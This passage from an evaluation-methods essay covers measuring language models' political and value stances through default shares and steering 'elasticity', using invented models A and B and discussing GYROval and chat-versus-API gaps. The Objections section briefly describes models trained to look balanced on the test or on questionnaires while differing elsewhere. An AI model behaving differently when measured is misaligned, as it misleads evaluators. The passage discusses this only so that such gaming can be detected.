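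In the basic design above, taking one sample per wording instead of five would require 80% fewer samples and widen the interval for the default by only about 3%. Using 200 questions with one sample per wording would require 60% fewer samples than the original design and narrow the interval by about 27%. Taking five samples does help estimate elasticity, because log-odds are hard to estimate for a question with only a few answers.

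### A report on models A and B

The table is a complete report for the invented models A and B, with the same default and steered shares as before. Shares count only answers that take a side. Unless a row is marked otherwise, the instructions are in the system prompt and have the standard strength. In cells with two numbers, the conservative one comes first.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
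| Left-coded share by default (95% interval) | 70% (63–77%) | 70% (63–77%) |
| Lowest and highest default share across ten wordings | 65–74% | 58–80% |
| Answers that take no side by default | 10% | 40% |
| Left-coded share with the neutral text | 71% | 69% |
| Left-coded share under the conservative instruction | 20% | 60% |
| Elasticity towards the conservative answer (95% interval) | 2.23 (1.87–2.59) | 0.44 (0.29–0.60) |
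| Left-coded share under the progressive instruction | 90% | 75% |
| Elasticity towards the progressive answer (95% interval) | 1.35 (0.90–1.80) | 0.25 (0.09–0.41) |
| Elasticity under the strong instructions | 2.58 / 1.74 | 0.40 / 0.31 |
| Elasticity with the instruction in the user's message | 2.00 / 1.24 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Shift in log-odds towards the asker's side | 1.25 / 0.67 | 0.09 / 0.05 |
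| Lowest rate of taking no side under any instruction | 1% | 33% |
| Shift to the right on other topics after a conservative instruction on taxes | 12 points | 1 point |

The elasticities come from the average shares so that readers can check them. A real report would calculate the shift for each question and average the shifts, which usually gives somewhat larger numbers. The intervals assume a ρ of 0.59 and a correlation between a question's steered and default answers of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. B's intervals are narrower because B mostly keeps its default pattern across questions, so differences between questions cancel out.

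Although both defaults are 70%, users who give no instructions would notice a difference. Across all answers, A gives the left-coded one 63% of the time and B only 42%, because B takes no side more often.

Model A follows instructions readily in both directions. It moves 0.88 further in log-odds (0.21 to 1.55) towards the conservative answer than towards the left-coded one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference, but the two instructions may not be equally strong. The model also shifts by 1.25 for a conservative asker who hasn't asked it to take a side, so that person gets the left-coded answer 40% of the time. If a developer wants the model to be conservative only on taxes, the instruction also changes its answers on other topics.

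The conservative instruction shifts B by 10 points, less than half the amount its default varies across wordings. If the share fell in all ten wordings, the effect is real but small. The strong instruction doesn't increase it, even though the share could fall much further. B's elasticity is 0.19 higher when the instruction comes from the user (−0.08 to 0.46), though this difference could be chance. If it is real, an audit of system prompts alone would understate how easily users can steer B.

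The number of questions matters a lot for a model like B. With 25 questions instead of 100, the interval for its progressive elasticity would be twice as wide, from −0.07 to 0.58, and would include zero. Extra samples of the same 25 questions would hardly narrow it.

To compare the models directly, the researcher should calculate the difference between their scores on each question and then average the differences. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third.

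### Moral values and personality

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire on cultural values that would suit this protocol with few changes. It has two scales, one of which runs from traditional to secular values. Each question describes a situation with two defensible courses of action, one for each end of a scale, and the score is the share of answers at one end.

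A researcher could replace the conservative and progressive instructions with instructions to give great weight to tradition or to secular reasoning. Suppose a model picks the secular option 80% of the time by default, 50% under the traditional instruction and 90% under the secular one. Its elasticities are then 1.39 towards tradition and 0.81 towards secular reasoning.

Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models, eleven of them also in Russian and at a second temperature. The models' rank order mostly held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, but scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. An evaluation should therefore report the default stance separately by topic and language. GYROval's roles are personas, so they belong with the steering results even if they don't mention values.

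A choice between two options may not predict what a model writes. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of another values questionnaire in which models' answers barely correlated with their free-text responses to situations (a median of 0.04). A values report should therefore include some free text, though it is harder to grade. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate how strongly texts expressed a value, the ratings disagreed 48% of the time on whether a text supported or opposed the value. Ranking texts against each other reduced this to 29%.

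The protocol also works for personality questionnaires if agreement and disagreement are the two sides and neutral answers count as abstentions. But individual answers are too noisy to report. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave such questionnaires to 50 models, and when a question was repeated with an identical prompt, the answers matched only 70.5% of the time. Models' averages over 35 repeated questions were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.915.

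### Objections

The choice of instructions is largely arbitrary, because nobody can draw a random sample of all possible conservative instructions. An elasticity of 2.23 describes model A's response to one particular text. Publishing the texts and using the same ones for every model makes comparisons fairer, but the results still may not hold for other texts. System prompts from real products would be a less arbitrary choice where researchers can get them.

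A default and an elasticity also simplify a more complicated profile. A model that moves a long way on taxes and not at all on abortion could have the same elasticity as one that moves moderately on both. Even the report on A and B needed 13 rows, and it gives almost no results by topic. Splitting 100 questions into eight topics would leave about 12 in each, and the interval for a default of 70% would grow to roughly 20 points either side, so detailed profiles need many more questions. Releasing the answers to every question would at least let other researchers look for patterns that are lost in the averages.

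Developers could also train their models to do well on the test. Averaging over many set-ups gives some protection against a milder form of gaming, in which a developer picks the set-up that makes its model look best. Messing estimates that pipelines designed with his method reduce the room for gaming a benchmark by about 43%. But averaging doesn't stop a developer from training on the test questions. To detect that, evaluators can keep some questions and instructions private and check whether a model behaves differently on the public ones. A developer could still train its model to look balanced on questionnaires in general, and only tests with ordinary writing tasks would be likely to reveal that.

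Another complaint is that high elasticity is unsurprising because models are meant to follow instructions. This is largely right for explicit personas, and the protocol doesn't treat high elasticity as a fault, but someone choosing between A and B for a product still needs to know their elasticity. The complaint applies less to the asker results, because those users didn't ask for a different answer.

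The hardest objection to answer is that tests through developer interfaces miss what happens in chat products, which add hidden prompts, memory and personalisation. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both routes. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface, and the correlation between the two rankings of the systems averaged only 0.52. On BBQ, the social-bias test, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the developer interface (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% against 93.9%).

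For the five systems with publicly circulated system prompts, adding those prompts reduced the average gap in either direction only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model. None of their benchmarks measures political stance, so the gap for stances could be larger or smaller. They also switched memory off, so their results don't include its effect.

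A smaller version of the protocol could run inside the chat product. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) offers a simple design that uses three new ChatGPT accounts. Two had memory on, one for a Republican persona and one for a Democratic persona. The third had memory off and was used to collect answers both without a persona and with each persona entered in ChatGPT's custom instructions. New accounts lack the years of mixed conversations that real users have. The Princeton audit avoids this problem by recruiting people with their own accounts, but that is slow and expensive, and asking 25,000 questions per model this way would not be feasible. Most reports will therefore have to rely on developer interfaces, and they should present their results as describing a model under a stated system prompt, not the chat product.
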